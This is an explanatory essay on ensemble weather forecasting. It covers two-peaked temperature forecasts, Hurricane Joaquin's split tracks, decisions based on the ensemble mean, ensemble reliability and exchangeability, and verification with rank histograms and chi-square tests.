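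The rates ranged from below 5% off the west coasts of many continents to above 30% in parts of central South America, the North Atlantic and the Antarctic Peninsula. Two peaks were more common in winter and over the oceans. In one forecast for the Southern Ocean, the warmer peak was close to freezing. The researchers suggest that the members in that peak had open water, while in the colder members sea ice insulated the air from the ocean. Elsewhere, a storm that forms in only some members could bring warm air to those members alone.

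In a follow-up, *Bimodality in Ensemble Forecasts of 2-Meter Temperature*, Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues (2022) looked for weather events behind the split forecasts. They grouped forecasts for different places and days by which members fell on the cold side, without using location or date. The groups covered connected areas and, on average, grew to a peak and then faded, as a weather system does. In the three regions they studied, the splits appeared to involve air blocked by the Andes, atmospheric waves passing over Southern Ocean sea ice, and breaking waves in the high-level winds near the Gulf Stream. This is good evidence that many of the splits are not accidents of sampling. But the 30 largest groups in each forecast contained only about 20% of the split forecasts, so most splits remain unexplained.

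In the 2021 study, the average distance between the two peaks reached about 15 °C in some land areas, including much of Canada and northern Russia in winter. The density at the higher peak was typically two to four times the density at the dip, which lay near the ensemble mean. On these figures, the mean is less likely than the values on either side of it, but far from impossible. If two equal groups lie 15 °C apart and the peaks are four times as high as the dip, the truth has about a 3% chance of falling within 1 °C of the midpoint, compared with about 11% for each peak.

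The real gap may be emptier than the smoothed distribution shows. Smoothing spreads each member's probability over nearby temperatures, and Bertossa and colleagues note that their rule for choosing its width tends to smooth a two-peaked distribution too much. With 50 members drawn from the cold-front example, the same rule would produce peaks only about three times as high as the dip, although the true ratio is over 100,000. Ratios of two to four could therefore come from either a moderate dip or a nearly empty gap. The researchers think the density between the peaks may have come close to zero in a few places, such as western Alaska in winter.

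They also did not check whether the real temperature tended to fall near one of the peaks, which they left to future work, so their figures describe only how ECMWF's model behaves. If the model separates into two groups more sharply than the atmosphere does, the real temperature will fall between the peaks more often than the ensemble suggests.

### Hurricane Joaquin's two tracks

Forecasts of Hurricane Joaquin split in this way in 2015. Nystrom, Zhang and colleagues, in *Predictability and Dynamics of Hurricane Joaquin (2015)*, studied a 60-member ensemble that Pennsylvania State University ran from 29 September, when the storm was north-northeast of the Bahamas. In nearly half the members the storm moved towards the East Coast of the United States, and in the rest it moved out to sea.

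To find out why the tracks split, the researchers repeated the forecasts with part of the starting state made identical in all the members. When every member began with the same conditions within 300 kilometres of the storm's centre, the tracks still split, and after 84 hours their spread was about 80% as large as in the original forecasts. The largest source of the split lay 600 to 900 kilometres from the storm, where small differences changed the low-level winds that steered it.

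The university also ran one forecast from the average of the members' starting states. In that forecast, Joaquin went out to sea and after about five days was well east of the middle of the ensemble. Because the model is nonlinear, a forecast from the average starting state can differ greatly from the average of the members' forecasts.

The National Hurricane Center had to publish a single track. Its *Tropical Storm Joaquin Discussion Number 10* (2015), from the early morning of 30 September, described several models that turned the storm back towards the coast, while ECMWF's model took it northeast, passing west of Bermuda. The official five-day forecast put the storm roughly 200 kilometres off Virginia.

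By that afternoon, more models had shifted towards landfall in the Carolinas or the mid-Atlantic states, and the official track moved to the coast as well. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Joaquin Discussion Number 12* (2015), the new track was close to the model consensus. It still lay well east of the models that forecast landfall, because the consensus included ECMWF's track out to sea. Henson (2015), in *Why Did the ECMWF Forecast Joaquin So Well?*, calls this splitting the difference. Joaquin stayed at sea, and the early forecasts caused false alarms along the East Coast.

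A track between the two groups was still possible. The British model had forecast one on the morning of 30 September, and a day later the National Hurricane Center reported that the British model and the main American model both lay between the extremes. A middle track also allowed the centre to move its forecast towards either group later without reversing itself. Henson notes that the centre avoids large swings between successive forecasts because they can confuse the public.

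But the public map did not show the split. The width of its "cone of uncertainty" is based on the average track errors of recent years, so the cone looked much as it would have if the models had agreed. The centre did say in its written discussions that the range of possible outcomes was large and that confidence was low beyond three days.

### A defence of the average

An average household size of 2.3 people is useful even though no household has 2.3 people. A water company can multiply it by the number of households to find how many people it has to supply. Defenders of the ensemble mean can likewise argue that it summarises the forecast and is not meant to be one of the scenarios.

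The mean temperature is enough for some purposes. Suppose a town's heating plant burns 10 tonnes of fuel a day at 0 °C, one tonne more for each degree below that and one less for each degree above. In the cold front example, it will burn about 15 tonnes or about 5, and 10 on average. Because fuel use rises in a straight line as the temperature falls, the mean temperature gives the expected fuel use exactly, whatever the shape of the distribution. That is all a manager needs to budget for many such days, but a manager who stocks 10 tonnes for tomorrow has a 50% chance of running out.

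The mean minimises squared error, so it is also the right basis for a decision when the cost of an error grows with its square. A power company that has such costs and must plan for a single temperature should plan for 0 °C.

ECMWF reports that beyond the short range the ensemble mean is generally more accurate than the control forecast, however large the spread. It also changes less from one day's forecast to the next. If accuracy means squared error, Leith's result would lead us to expect this advantage, but the advantage is little evidence that squared error matches a particular user's losses. ECMWF advises using probabilities instead of the mean when the spread is large, especially for rain and cloud. It also suggests plotting the two together, such as the mean pressure overlaid with the probability of gales, so that users can see both the general pattern and the risk.

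### A frost decision

In many cases damage starts at a threshold, so the loss is neither linear nor quadratic. Suppose a crop dies if the temperature falls below −3 °C. Protecting it for the night costs 1 unit of money and losing it costs 5, so protection is worth buying when the risk is above 20%. Suppose also that the forecast has the same two temperature groups as in the cold-front example, but the cold group now has a probability of 30%.

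The mean is 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × 5, or +2 °C. A grower who hears only this number does nothing, as with the orchard's point forecast. A more careful grower might fit a bell curve to the mean and the spread. The variance is 1 within the groups plus 0.3 × 0.7 × 10² = 21 between them, so the standard deviation is √22, or about 4.7 °C. The bell curve gives a 14% chance of a temperature below −3 °C. Since that is under 20%, this grower doesn't protect the crop either.

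The true risk is 29%, because nearly all of the cold group lies below −3 °C and practically none of the warm group does. Leaving the crop unprotected therefore costs 0.29 × 5, or about 1.5 units on average, compared with 1 for protecting it. Both growers make the wrong choice, even though both have the correct mean and one also has the correct spread.

A bell curve can also be wrong in the other direction. The table compares the bell curve's probabilities with the true ones for crops that die at different temperatures.

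| Crop dies below | True risk | Risk from the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| −8 °C | 0.04% | 1.7% |
| −6 °C | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| −3 °C | 29% | 14% |
| +1 °C | 30% | 42% |

The true risk of the temperature falling below a threshold hardly changes as the threshold rises from −3 to +1 °C, because almost no outcomes lie in that range. The bell curve puts a large share of its probability there. A grower who relied on it would waste money protecting a plant that dies below +1 °C and costs 35% of its value to protect.

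Whether the difference matters therefore depends on the threshold and the cost of protection. If protecting the first crop cost only 0.5 units, the grower should act on a risk above 10%, and the bell curve would lead to the right decision. Bertossa and colleagues describe a similar danger for wildfire forecasts in southern Australia, where 15% to 20% of summer forecasts had two peaks, about 10 °C apart on average. The warmer peak might exceed the temperature at which the fire risk becomes high, while a bell curve fitted to all the members could make that risk look low.

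The grower can avoid assuming a shape for the distribution by counting ensemble members. In a 51-member ensemble drawn from the true distribution, about 15 members would on average be below −3 °C. About 8% of the time, however, 10 or fewer would be that cold by chance, and the grower would wrongly leave the crop unprotected. Counting also works only if the ensemble gives the cold group the right probability. If the front comes on only one in ten of the nights when 30% of the members forecast it, the real risk is about 10%, and the grower should not pay for protection.

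## What makes an ensemble reliable, and are its members equally likely?

When a reliable ensemble forecasts a 30% chance of frost, frost occurs on about 30% of those nights, and the same holds for every other probability. Talagrand, Candille and Descamps (2009), in *On Some Aspects of Ensemble Prediction*, write this as p′(p) = p, where p is the forecast probability and p′(p) is how often the event follows such a forecast. They apply the same rule to whole predictive distributions. Over all the occasions when forecasters issue a distribution F, the outcomes should have the distribution F.

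Meteorologists also call an ensemble reliable if the truth behaves like one more member. Bröcker and Kantz (2011) make this precise in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*. Several uncertain quantities are exchangeable if relabelling them doesn't change their joint distribution, meaning the probability of every combination of values. Suppose that each night someone writes 50 members' temperatures and the true one on 51 unlabelled cards. If the truth is exchangeable with the members, even a statistician who has studied years of such cards has only a 1 in 51 chance of picking out the true one.

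Exchangeable quantities need not be independent. If an urn holds ten red and ten blue balls, drawing a red one and keeping it makes a second red one less likely, but red then blue is still as likely as blue then red. Ensemble members are also dependent. Over a whole winter, a low temperature in member 1 makes a low temperature in member 2 more likely, because both are probably forecasts for a cold night. Bröcker and Kantz therefore suggest that forecasters assume members are exchangeable, which is a weaker assumption than independence.

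In a reliable ensemble, over many forecasts, each member has the same mean and variance as the truth and correlates with the truth as strongly as with another member (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025, *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*). An ensemble fails the correlation condition if its members share a model fault that makes them agree with each other more than with reality.

Careless processing can also break the symmetry between the truth and the members. Suppose forecasters express each year's temperature as a departure from the average of 20 other years. With one true temperature and ten members per year, they average 20 values for the truth but 200 for the members. The average of fewer values is noisier, so if all the values are independent, it inflates the variance of the truth by about 5%, compared with 0.5% for the members. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise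 paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (2024) avoids this by comparing each member only with its own forecasts for other years.

The two definitions agree when the ensemble is large, because the share of members with frost is very close to the probability of frost. They can disagree when the ensemble is small. Suppose frost comes on 30% of nights and a model with no skill draws ten members at random from climatology. The truth is exchangeable with the members. But on about 15% of nights, at least five of the ten members will show frost by chance, and frost will still come on only 30% of those nights. Dirkson and Buehner note that small ensembles tend to look overconfident in this way, especially when the weather is hard to predict.

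A skilful small ensemble has a milder version of the problem. If the true probability of frost varies from night to night, with all values from 0 to 100% equally likely, then the correct probability after seeing k frosty members out of n is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For the orchard, with one frosty member in five, that is 29% instead of 20%. With ten frosty members in 50, it is 21%.

### Why reliability takes many forecasts to check

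One night's weather can't show whether a 20% chance of frost was the right forecast. Talagrand and colleagues point out that no one can observe a probability, before or after the event, so forecasters can only check an ensemble statistically. They make an exception for extreme cases, such as when the truth lies far outside a narrow ensemble.

Checking reliability can take many forecasts. If a system is reliable, 25 nights with a 20% forecast of frost should bring five frosts on average, give or take two. But five frosts would also be unsurprising if the real risk were 10% or 30%. Over 400 such nights, the typical error in the observed frequency falls to 2 percentage points, which is small enough to tell these risks apart.

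Checking the reliability of forecasts takes impractically long for rare events. Talagrand and colleagues consider an event that happens about four times a year and a centre that issues one ten-day forecast each day. They estimate that it would take ten years to check a forecast probability of 1 in 100, and 50 years to check 1 in 500. By then the centre would have changed its model many times.

Reliability is even harder to check for whole maps. One of their examples is a five-member forecast for 165 grid points over the North Atlantic, with the values at each point divided into three ranges. The five members can fall into those ranges in 21 ways at each point, which makes about 10^218 possible forecasts for the map. Three winters provide only about 450 actual forecasts. Forecasters therefore mostly check one quantity at a time. An ensemble that passes this check at every town could still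 misjudge the chance that two towns freeze on the same night.

A forecaster with enough past cases can correct an unreliable system. If the event has followed only 10% of the system's 30% forecasts, the forecaster can publish 10% the next time the system gives 30%, provided the system's behaviour has not changed. But reliability alone does not make a forecast useful. A forecaster who announces the climatological chance of frost every night is perfectly reliable, as Talagrand and colleagues note, and tells the grower nothing specific to tonight.

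### Equally likely to be closest to the truth

Forecasters often call the members of an ensemble equally likely. A common explanation is that each member has the same chance of being closest to the truth. Many ensembles have this property, but it is much weaker than reliability.

If renumbering an ensemble's n members leaves the joint distribution of the members and the truth unchanged, then each member is equally likely to be closest to the truth. This condition means that the members are exchangeable with one another and that none has a special relationship with the truth. Swapping the numbers 1 and 2 turns the event "member 1 is closest" into the event "member 2 is closest" without changing any probabilities, so the two events are equally likely. The same is true of every other pair. Ignoring ties, exactly one member is closest, so the n equal probabilities add up to 1 and each is 1/n,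 or 2% for 50 members.

This proof holds wherever the truth lies. Suppose the 50 members come from a bell curve centred on 3 °C and the truth comes from one centred on 0 °C, both with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Each member still has a 2% chance of being closest to the truth. Yet the truth is colder than all 50 members on about 75% of nights, compared with one night in 51 for a reliable ensemble. Frost occurs on half of all nights, but the average forecast probability of frost is about 0.1%.

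The equal chances justify giving the members equal weights, because a forecaster would have no reason to favour any particular one. They don't show that the resulting probabilities are right, because that also requires the truth to be exchangeable with the members. Here the forecaster could achieve that by subtracting 3 degrees from every member.

The members' equal chances of being closest to the truth also apply to their labels, not to their positions after sorting from lowest to highest. Suppose 50 members and the truth all come from a uniform distribution, in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The members divide that range into 51 gaps, and the truth is equally likely to fall into any of them. An interior member is closest if the truth falls in the nearer half of the gap on either side of it, which has a probability of 1/51, or 1.96%. The lowest member is closest if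 the truth falls anywhere below it or in the nearer half of the gap above it, which has a probability of 1.5/51, or 2.94%. The highest member has the same probability.

Member 17 could rank anywhere from lowest to highest. Its chance, averaged over the possible ranks, is (2 × 2.94% + 48 × 1.96%)/50, which is again 2%.

After the run, each member's chance of being closest to the actual temperature depends on the members' values. If the temperature in the orchard follows a bell curve with a mean of 2 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the members at −1 and 5 °C each have a 16% chance, those at 1 and 3 °C each have 24%, and the one at 2 °C has 20%.

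### Members that are not alike

The control forecast is not interchangeable with the perturbed members, because it starts from the best estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. ECMWF compared the control with a perturbed member in the winter of 2016–17, using the height of the pressure surface about five kilometres up over the Northern Hemisphere. Their errors were similar for about two and a half days, but by day 10 the control's error was about what the perturbed member's had been nearly a day earlier.

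In a perfect ensemble, a perturbed member should have about twice the control's squared error from the start. ECMWF's chart may not contradict this, because its scale extends to the size of the squared errors at day 10, and the early errors are so small on that scale that a doubling would hardly be visible.

At a single place, the control is about as likely as any other member to be closest to the truth. Suppose the temperature follows a bell curve, the control lies at its centre, and the ensemble is perfect. Palmer and colleagues calculated that the control then beats any one perturbed member 65% of the time. But its chance of being the closest of all 51 members is only about 2%. Many perturbed members also lie near the centre, so when the truth falls there, one of them is usually closer than the control.

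Across a hemisphere, the control nearly always has a smaller error than every perturbed member. By the same calculation, the chance that any of the 50 perturbed members has a smaller error than the control over 100 independent quantities is at most about 1 in 20,000. ECMWF's phrase "equally valid" is therefore a reasonable guide to counting members at one place, but a poor description of their errors over a large area. Even at one place, the control isn't exactly a random draw, because it always starts near the middle of the ensemble. Including it makes the ensemble slightly too narrow, but the effect is small because it is only one member in 51.

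Members differ more seriously in some other ensembles, such as seasonal forecasts that combine runs started on different dates, where the later runs use newer observations. *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts* (2015) examines one such ensemble, with three starting dates, in forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that strongly affects European winters. The researchers treated one member as the truth and repeated their analysis. If all the members were exchangeable, that member should have responded to the predictable signal as strongly as the others, but the analysis gave a probability of about 95% that the others responded more weakly. The different starting dates may be a cause, although the researchers did not test that.

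A simple test of whether ensemble members are statistically alike is to record how often each one is the coldest, second coldest and so on within its own ensemble. If the members are exchangeable, each one occupies every rank equally often. *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model* (2018) uses this test and, if an ensemble fails, recommends splitting it into groups whose members are exchangeable with one another. A forecaster can then estimate a separate weight for each group. Bröcker and Kantz do not apply the "equally likely" interpretation to ensembles built from very different models.

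### Do ensembles waste information?

Feng, Toth and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ensemble forecasting: A foray of dynamics into the realm of statistics* that the lower accuracy of perturbed members is a reason to doubt ensembles altogether. They studied 180 forecasts from the winter of 2017–18, made with the 20-member ensemble of the National Centers for Environmental Prediction, the American counterpart of ECMWF. Over the northern mid-latitudes, even the best perturbed member had a larger average error than the control until about day 3.5.

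Feng and colleagues also split each forecast's departure from climatology into two parts. One part has the same pattern as the real departure, and they call its squared size, relative to that of the real departure, Information. The rest is Noise. The perturbed members and the ensemble mean had as much Information as the control had about 18 hours later in its run, which they equate with losing eight years of progress in weather forecasting. In their view, the ensemble mean has a smaller error only because averaging removes more Noise than Information. They conclude that a rational user would gain more from the control, and they suggest using the errors of past forecasts to attach probabilities to it, which would take a small fraction of the computing an ensemble needs.

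Feng and colleagues ran a check that weakens their own argument. They repeated the analysis with a randomly chosen member in place of the truth, so that the truth was by construction one more member. The remaining members did worse than the control until about day 5, even longer than before. Feng and colleagues infer that better methods cannot remove the problem. But the same result shows that the members of a reliable ensemble can have larger errors than the control, and Leith's factor of two requires them to. Even the true weather, used as a forecast of one of the members, would have about twice the control's squared error.

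Feng and colleagues also object that the ensemble does not contain reality. They count the truth as contained only if some member is closer to it than the control is, measured over the whole region. Their errors behaved as if the region had about 33 independent quantities. In Palmer and colleagues' table, a perturbed member of a perfect ensemble has a 2% chance of being closer to the truth than the control with 20 quantities, and a 0.04% chance with 50. Even a perfect ensemble of 20 members will therefore usually fail this test. The objection is a fair warning to anyone who expects one member to match the whole map. But growers and storm forecasters mostly need the probability of a particular event, which can be right even when no member gets the entire hemisphere right.

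The loss of Information in the ensemble mean is harder to dismiss, but the measure falls when departures from normal shrink, even if the forecast is just as informative. Halving every departure cuts Information to a quarter, and averaging an ensemble shrinks departures in the same way. *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025), which uses a related pair of measures, reports that information, noise and the size of the departures all decline towards zero in ensemble means, while single forecasts keep departures of a realistic size.

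At a lead time where a perfect ensemble can predict half the variance of the weather, the ensemble mean has a correlation of 0.71 with the truth, an Information of 0.25 and a squared error of 50% of the climatological variance. A control forecast with realistic variance and a correlation of 0.6 has more Information, 0.36, but also a larger squared error, 64% of the climatological variance even after the best possible flattening.

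A betting exercise by Palmer and colleagues comes close to testing an ensemble against a method that needs less computing, a single forecast with a spread based on its past errors. An imaginary casino used a bell curve of this kind, centred on ECMWF's best single forecast, to set odds on the temperature at Heathrow airport seven days ahead. A gambler divided the stakes according to probabilities based on the ensemble and reinvested all the winnings. Over 2003, £1 grew to more than £10^30, an average gain of about 21% a day. The gambler also won at every other lead time from one to ten days.

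That is strong evidence against the casino's method, which used the same width every day and did not flatten the forecast. Feng and colleagues would allow the width to vary and the forecast to be flattened, so their proposal might have done better. A second result gives them some support. When the casino used the ensemble's odds, a gambler who combined the ensemble with the single forecast won at lead times of up to four days. The unperturbed forecast therefore had information that the ensemble lacked at short range, though it was also run at higher resolution.

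The choice between the two approaches depends largely on whether an ensemble can identify the uncertain days. Suppose the control predicts 2 °C on two equally common kinds of night, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree on one kind and 4 degrees on the other. The risk of frost is 2% on the first and 31% on the second. If heating costs 1,000 euros a night and a frost causes a loss of 10,000, a grower who knows which kind of night is coming heats only on the uncertain ones and pays about 610 euros a night on average. A grower who uses a single margin for both kinds estimates the risk at 25% every night, so always heats and pays 1,000 euros a night.

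Feng and colleagues doubt that ensembles separate such nights well, because spread accounts for only about a tenth of the daily variation in error size. They would instead look for past forecasts made in similar weather. That could work for common situations, but it is less promising for a storm like Joaquin, whose two possible tracks depended on small differences in the winds hundreds of kilometres away.

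### Is the truth at the centre of the climate models?

Climate scientists have also disagreed about where the truth lies in an ensemble. Annan describes the dispute in *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010), a post on julesandjames about a paper he wrote with Hargreaves. Many had assumed that independent groups simulating the same climate would produce models scattered evenly around the truth, so the average of the models should approach the truth as more groups joined. When it did not, some concluded that the models were biased or that their range was too narrow.

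If the errors of different models are independent and average zero, averaging the models reduces the error. With 20 models and a typical error of 2 degrees, the average would have an RMSE of 0.45 degrees, and with enough models it would be almost perfect. If the truth is instead one more draw from the same distribution as the models, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the average of 20 models has an RMSE of 2.05 degrees, and adding more models can never bring it below 2.

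Annan finds it implausible that models are scattered evenly around the truth. Nobody knows the truth, so modellers have no way to centre their models on it, and adding more models without new knowledge should not lead to perfect predictions. Observations also routinely lie some distance from the average of the models. He argues that modellers' choices reflect their uncertain beliefs about the climate. If their uncertainty is about as large as their actual errors, the truth will look like a typical model.

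The two views give very different forecasts of climate sensitivity, the long-term warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. If each model is equally likely to be above or below the truth, independently of the others, then between 6 and 14 of 20 models should lie below it about 96% of the time. Annan applied this reasoning to the models in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and got a 90% range of 2.7 to 3.4 °C, which he calls absurd. Treating the truth as one more draw gave 2.1 to 4.4 °C. The ends of that wider range depend on a few outlying models, so he has more confidence in the 70% range, 2.3 to 4.3 °C.

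A reader of the post objected that real weather fluctuates naturally, so observations could differ from the models' average even if the models were centred on the true climate. Annan replied that he and Hargreaves were comparing long-term averages, in which such fluctuations are small compared with the models' errors.

Each model is equally likely to be closest to the truth whether the models scatter independently around the truth or the truth is one more draw from the same distribution, so this chance cannot distinguish the two cases. Annan and Hargreaves instead sorted the models' values for temperature, rainfall and sea-level pressure, and counted how often the observations fell in each position among them. The observations fell in all positions nearly equally often, as they would if the truth were one more model. The departures from equal frequency were statistically significant but small,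 and suggested that the models scatter slightly too widely. Since there is only one climate, the counts come from many places instead of many occasions, and neighbouring places do not provide independent evidence. Annan also acknowledges that a good match with the observed climate does not show that the models' predictions for the future are good.

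## How does a rank histogram test reliability?

Annan and Hargreaves checked their climate models by sorting the models' values and counting where the observations fell among them. Weather forecasters do the same with ensembles and call the resulting bar chart a rank histogram. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, credits the idea to three independent proposals. Anderson published it in 1996. Hamill and Colucci (1997), in *Verification of Eta-RSM Short-Range Ensemble Forecasts*, followed with a study of forecasts from a 15-member American ensemble on 15 days. Talagrand, Vautard and Strauss (1997) presented theirs at an ECMWF workshop, in *Evaluation of probabilistic prediction systems*. Many forecasters call the chart a Talagrand diagram.

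Suppose a nine-member ensemble forecasts the minimum temperature in the orchard. On the first night the members, sorted from coldest to warmest, are −2, 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 °C. They divide the temperature scale into ten bins: one below −2 °C, eight between neighbouring members and one above 7 °C. The thermometer reads 3.4 °C, which is warmer than six members, so the truth has rank 7 and the forecaster adds one to the count in the seventh bin. The next night's members create ten new bins, and the forecaster again records only the rank.

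After 1,000 nights with a reliable ensemble, the truth should have fallen in each bin about 100 times. The counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, so a count of 85 or 115 would not be surprising. A rank doesn't show how far the truth was from the ensemble members, so readings of 7.1 °C and 25 °C on the first night would both go in the tenth bin.

### Why a reliable ensemble gives a flat histogram

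If the truth is exchangeable with the members, swapping its label with a member's changes no probabilities. The truth is therefore as likely to be the third coldest of the ten values as member 1 is, and the same goes for members 2 to 9. Ignoring ties, exactly one of the ten values is the third coldest, so the ten equal probabilities add up to 1 and each is 1/10. The same argument works for every other rank, and with n members each rank has a probability of 1/(n + 1).

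The proof that each member is equally likely to be closest to the truth used the same kind of argument, but it required only that the members be exchangeable with one another. This argument also requires the truth to be exchangeable with the members, so a rank histogram can reveal an unreliable ensemble. Some unreliable ensembles also produce flat histograms, so a flat histogram does not prove that an ensemble is reliable.

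Real ensembles can break the symmetry by design. Talagrand, Candille and Descamps (2007), in *On Some Aspects of Validation of Probabilistic Prediction*, note that ECMWF's starting perturbations came in opposite pairs. Suppose 50 members form 25 such pairs around the control, and the truth has the same distribution as any one member. Early in the forecast, while the pairs are symmetric, the truth falls in the middle bin 1 time in 26 and in each other bin 1 time in 52.

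### Two groups of outcomes

The proof doesn't assume that the distribution is a bell curve or that it stays the same every night. In the cold-front example, the temperature is equally likely to be near −5 °C or near +5 °C. Typically, four or five of the nine members are cold and the rest are warm, with a gap of nearly 8 degrees between the groups. The truth comes from the same distribution as the members, so each rank still has a probability of 1/10.

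The truth falls in the wide gap on about 20% of nights. This happens when it is the warmest of the cold values or the coldest of the warm ones, each with a probability of about 1/10. Either way it lies near the edge of a group, so it is almost never close to the ensemble mean in the middle of the gap.

The histogram stays flat because the gap's rank changes from night to night. When exactly four members are cold, the gap is the fifth bin, and the truth falls there 18% of the time. On other nights the fifth bin lies inside one of the groups, and the truth falls there only about 7% of the time, which brings the overall share to 10%. A histogram of only the nights with four cold members would show a spike in the fifth bin, even though the ensemble is perfectly reliable.

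If the ensemble were instead nine draws from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the two groups, the truth would have rank 2 or 9 on about a third of nights and rank 5 or 6 on only about 6%. A reliable ensemble would give 20% for each pair, so the histogram would have two humps with a dip between them. If the two-group ensemble were wrong and the real temperature always stayed close to 0 °C, the truth would have rank 5 or 6 on about half of nights. A histogram could therefore help answer the question Bertossa and colleagues left open, whether real temperatures tend to fall near one of the forecast peaks.

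### Reading the shape

Suppose the truth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the nine members are drawn from a bell curve that either matches it or differs in one respect. The table shows the share of nights on which the truth falls outside or inside the members' range.

| Ensemble | Truth below all nine | Truth inside the range | Truth above all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
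| Reliable | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Standard deviation of 1 degree | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Standard deviation of 4 degrees | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| 2 degrees too warm | 34% | 64% | 2% |

An ensemble with too little spread leaves the truth outside its range too often, which overfills the end bins and makes a U shape. Too much spread makes a dome. A bias makes a slope, and its direction is easy to misread because the truth falls too often in the *coldest* bins when the members are too warm. Faults can combine. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, simulated a forecast with a lower tail that was too light, an upper tail that was too heavy and too little probability in between, and its histogram had none of these three shapes.

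Hamill (2001) warns in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that a U shape can come from a conditional bias, one that depends on the situation, as well as from too little spread. Suppose the ensemble has the right spread but is 2 degrees too warm on clear nights and 2 degrees too cold on cloudy ones. The histograms for the two kinds of night slope in opposite directions, and together they form a U with about 18% of nights in each end bin. Widening this ensemble would be the wrong fix. Separate histograms for clear and cloudy nights would reveal the two biases.

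### Ties and thermometer errors

Rainfall often produces ties. If the truth is 0 millimetres and four of the nine members are also dry, the truth could have any rank from 1 to 5. Forecasters choose one of the five at random, because always choosing the lowest would pile the dry days into the first bin and suggest a bias that doesn't exist. But random choice makes the histogram less informative in dry places. If the truth and every member are zero on 600 days out of 1,000, those days add about 60 to each of the ten bins, and only the other 400 test the ensemble.

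Observation errors make a good ensemble look too narrow, because thermometer readings scatter more widely than the true temperature does. If a reliable nine-member ensemble has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees and the thermometer's errors have the same standard deviation, the reading falls outside the ensemble on about a third of nights instead of a fifth. One remedy is to add similar random errors to the members. Talagrand and colleagues point out that the histogram then measures how well the ensemble predicts observations, which is slightly different from how well it predicts reality.

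Using a model's reconstruction of the weather as the truth can cause the opposite problem. Smith and Hansen (2004) write in *Extending the Limits of Ensemble Forecast Verification with the Minimum Spanning Tree* that converting observations into the model's terms can place the truth artificially close to the ensemble members.

### Forecasts that are not independent

*Ensembles Lessons*, a training course from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, describes adding one count for every grid cell of every forecast. Its example uses a ten-member ensemble over several weeks. This produces very large counts, but neighbouring cells tend to have similar errors. Hamill advises testing for flatness only with cases far enough apart in time and space to count as independent.

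Correlation over time can produce a convincing slope in a rank histogram by accident. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues simulated a series of 1,000 cases in which each value depended strongly on the one before. The forecasts and observations came from the same distribution, yet one histogram sloped clearly, as if the forecasts were biased. The researchers could tell that the slope was an accident only after they repeated the simulation 20 times and plotted the range of counts in each bin.

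For real forecasts, we cannot rerun history to see how much each bin's count could have varied by chance, so Marzban and colleagues resample the record many times. They draw random blocks of about three months, which keep the correlations between nearby days.

In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that forecasters should abandon the rank histogram because correlations between members distort it, but they later withdrew that conclusion. They had reached it by using the histogram to judge whether the forecasts vary as much over the years as the real weather does, which it does not test. Wilks showed in 2010 that the histogram still measures the ensemble's spread correctly when members are correlated.

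### How flat is flat enough?

With 51 ensemble members, the truth can take 52 ranks, so 100 forecasts leave about two per bin and the histogram looks ragged even if the ensemble is perfect. Merging neighbouring ranks into wider bins helps. If the ranks don't divide evenly into the bins, Heinrich gives each rank an equal slice of a scale from 0 to 1 and puts each truth at a random point in the slice for its rank. The forecaster can then divide the scale into any number of bins.

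Heinrich asked more than 15 statisticians to judge by eye whether histograms were flat. A simple measure of distance from flatness, with a single cut-off, matched four out of five of their 432 judgments. By that cut-off, a reliable system with 100 forecasts has about a 5% chance of looking unreliable if its histogram has five bins, and about a 33% chance if it has nine. Heinrich recommends about ten bins at most, and never only two, because a two-bin histogram cannot show whether the forecasts' spread is wrong.

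The chi-square test replaces the eye with a calculation. Suppose 100 independent forecasts fall into five bins with counts of 30, 15, 12, 16 and 27, where a flat histogram would have 20 in each. The test squares each bin's difference from 20, divides by 20 and adds the results:

(100 + 25 + 64 + 16 + 49) / 20 = 12.7

If the ensemble were reliable, a total this large would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so the U shape is probably real. Heinrich advises running such tests on the original ranks and merging them only for the plot, because merging discards information. Heinrich also considers two other tests, one that adds up the absolute differences and one that uses entropy. Wilks compared all three in 2019 and recommended chi-square, partly because it is generally better at detecting ensembles that are too narrow, the most common fault.

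The chi-square statistic ignores the order of the bins. The same five counts in the order 12, 30, 16, 27, 15 also give 12.7, although that pattern suggests no obvious fault, so forecasters still need to look at the shape of the histogram. A high p-value is weak evidence of reliability when there are few forecasts, and with very many forecasts the test will reject an ensemble whose faults are too small to matter.

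### The version for continuous distributions

Economists often forecast a smooth distribution instead of an ensemble. In place of the rank, they can use the probability integral transform (PIT), the share of the forecast probability that lies below the outcome. If the forecast for the orchard is a bell curve with a mean of 2 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the thermometer reads 3 °C, the PIT is 0.69. When the forecasts are right, the outcome falls below the forecast's 30% point 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. PIT values therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat.

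Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, added a second requirement, that the PIT values be independent of one another. If each day's forecast is the true distribution given everything that has happened before, today's PIT is uniformly distributed whatever the past was, so past PIT values don't help predict today's.

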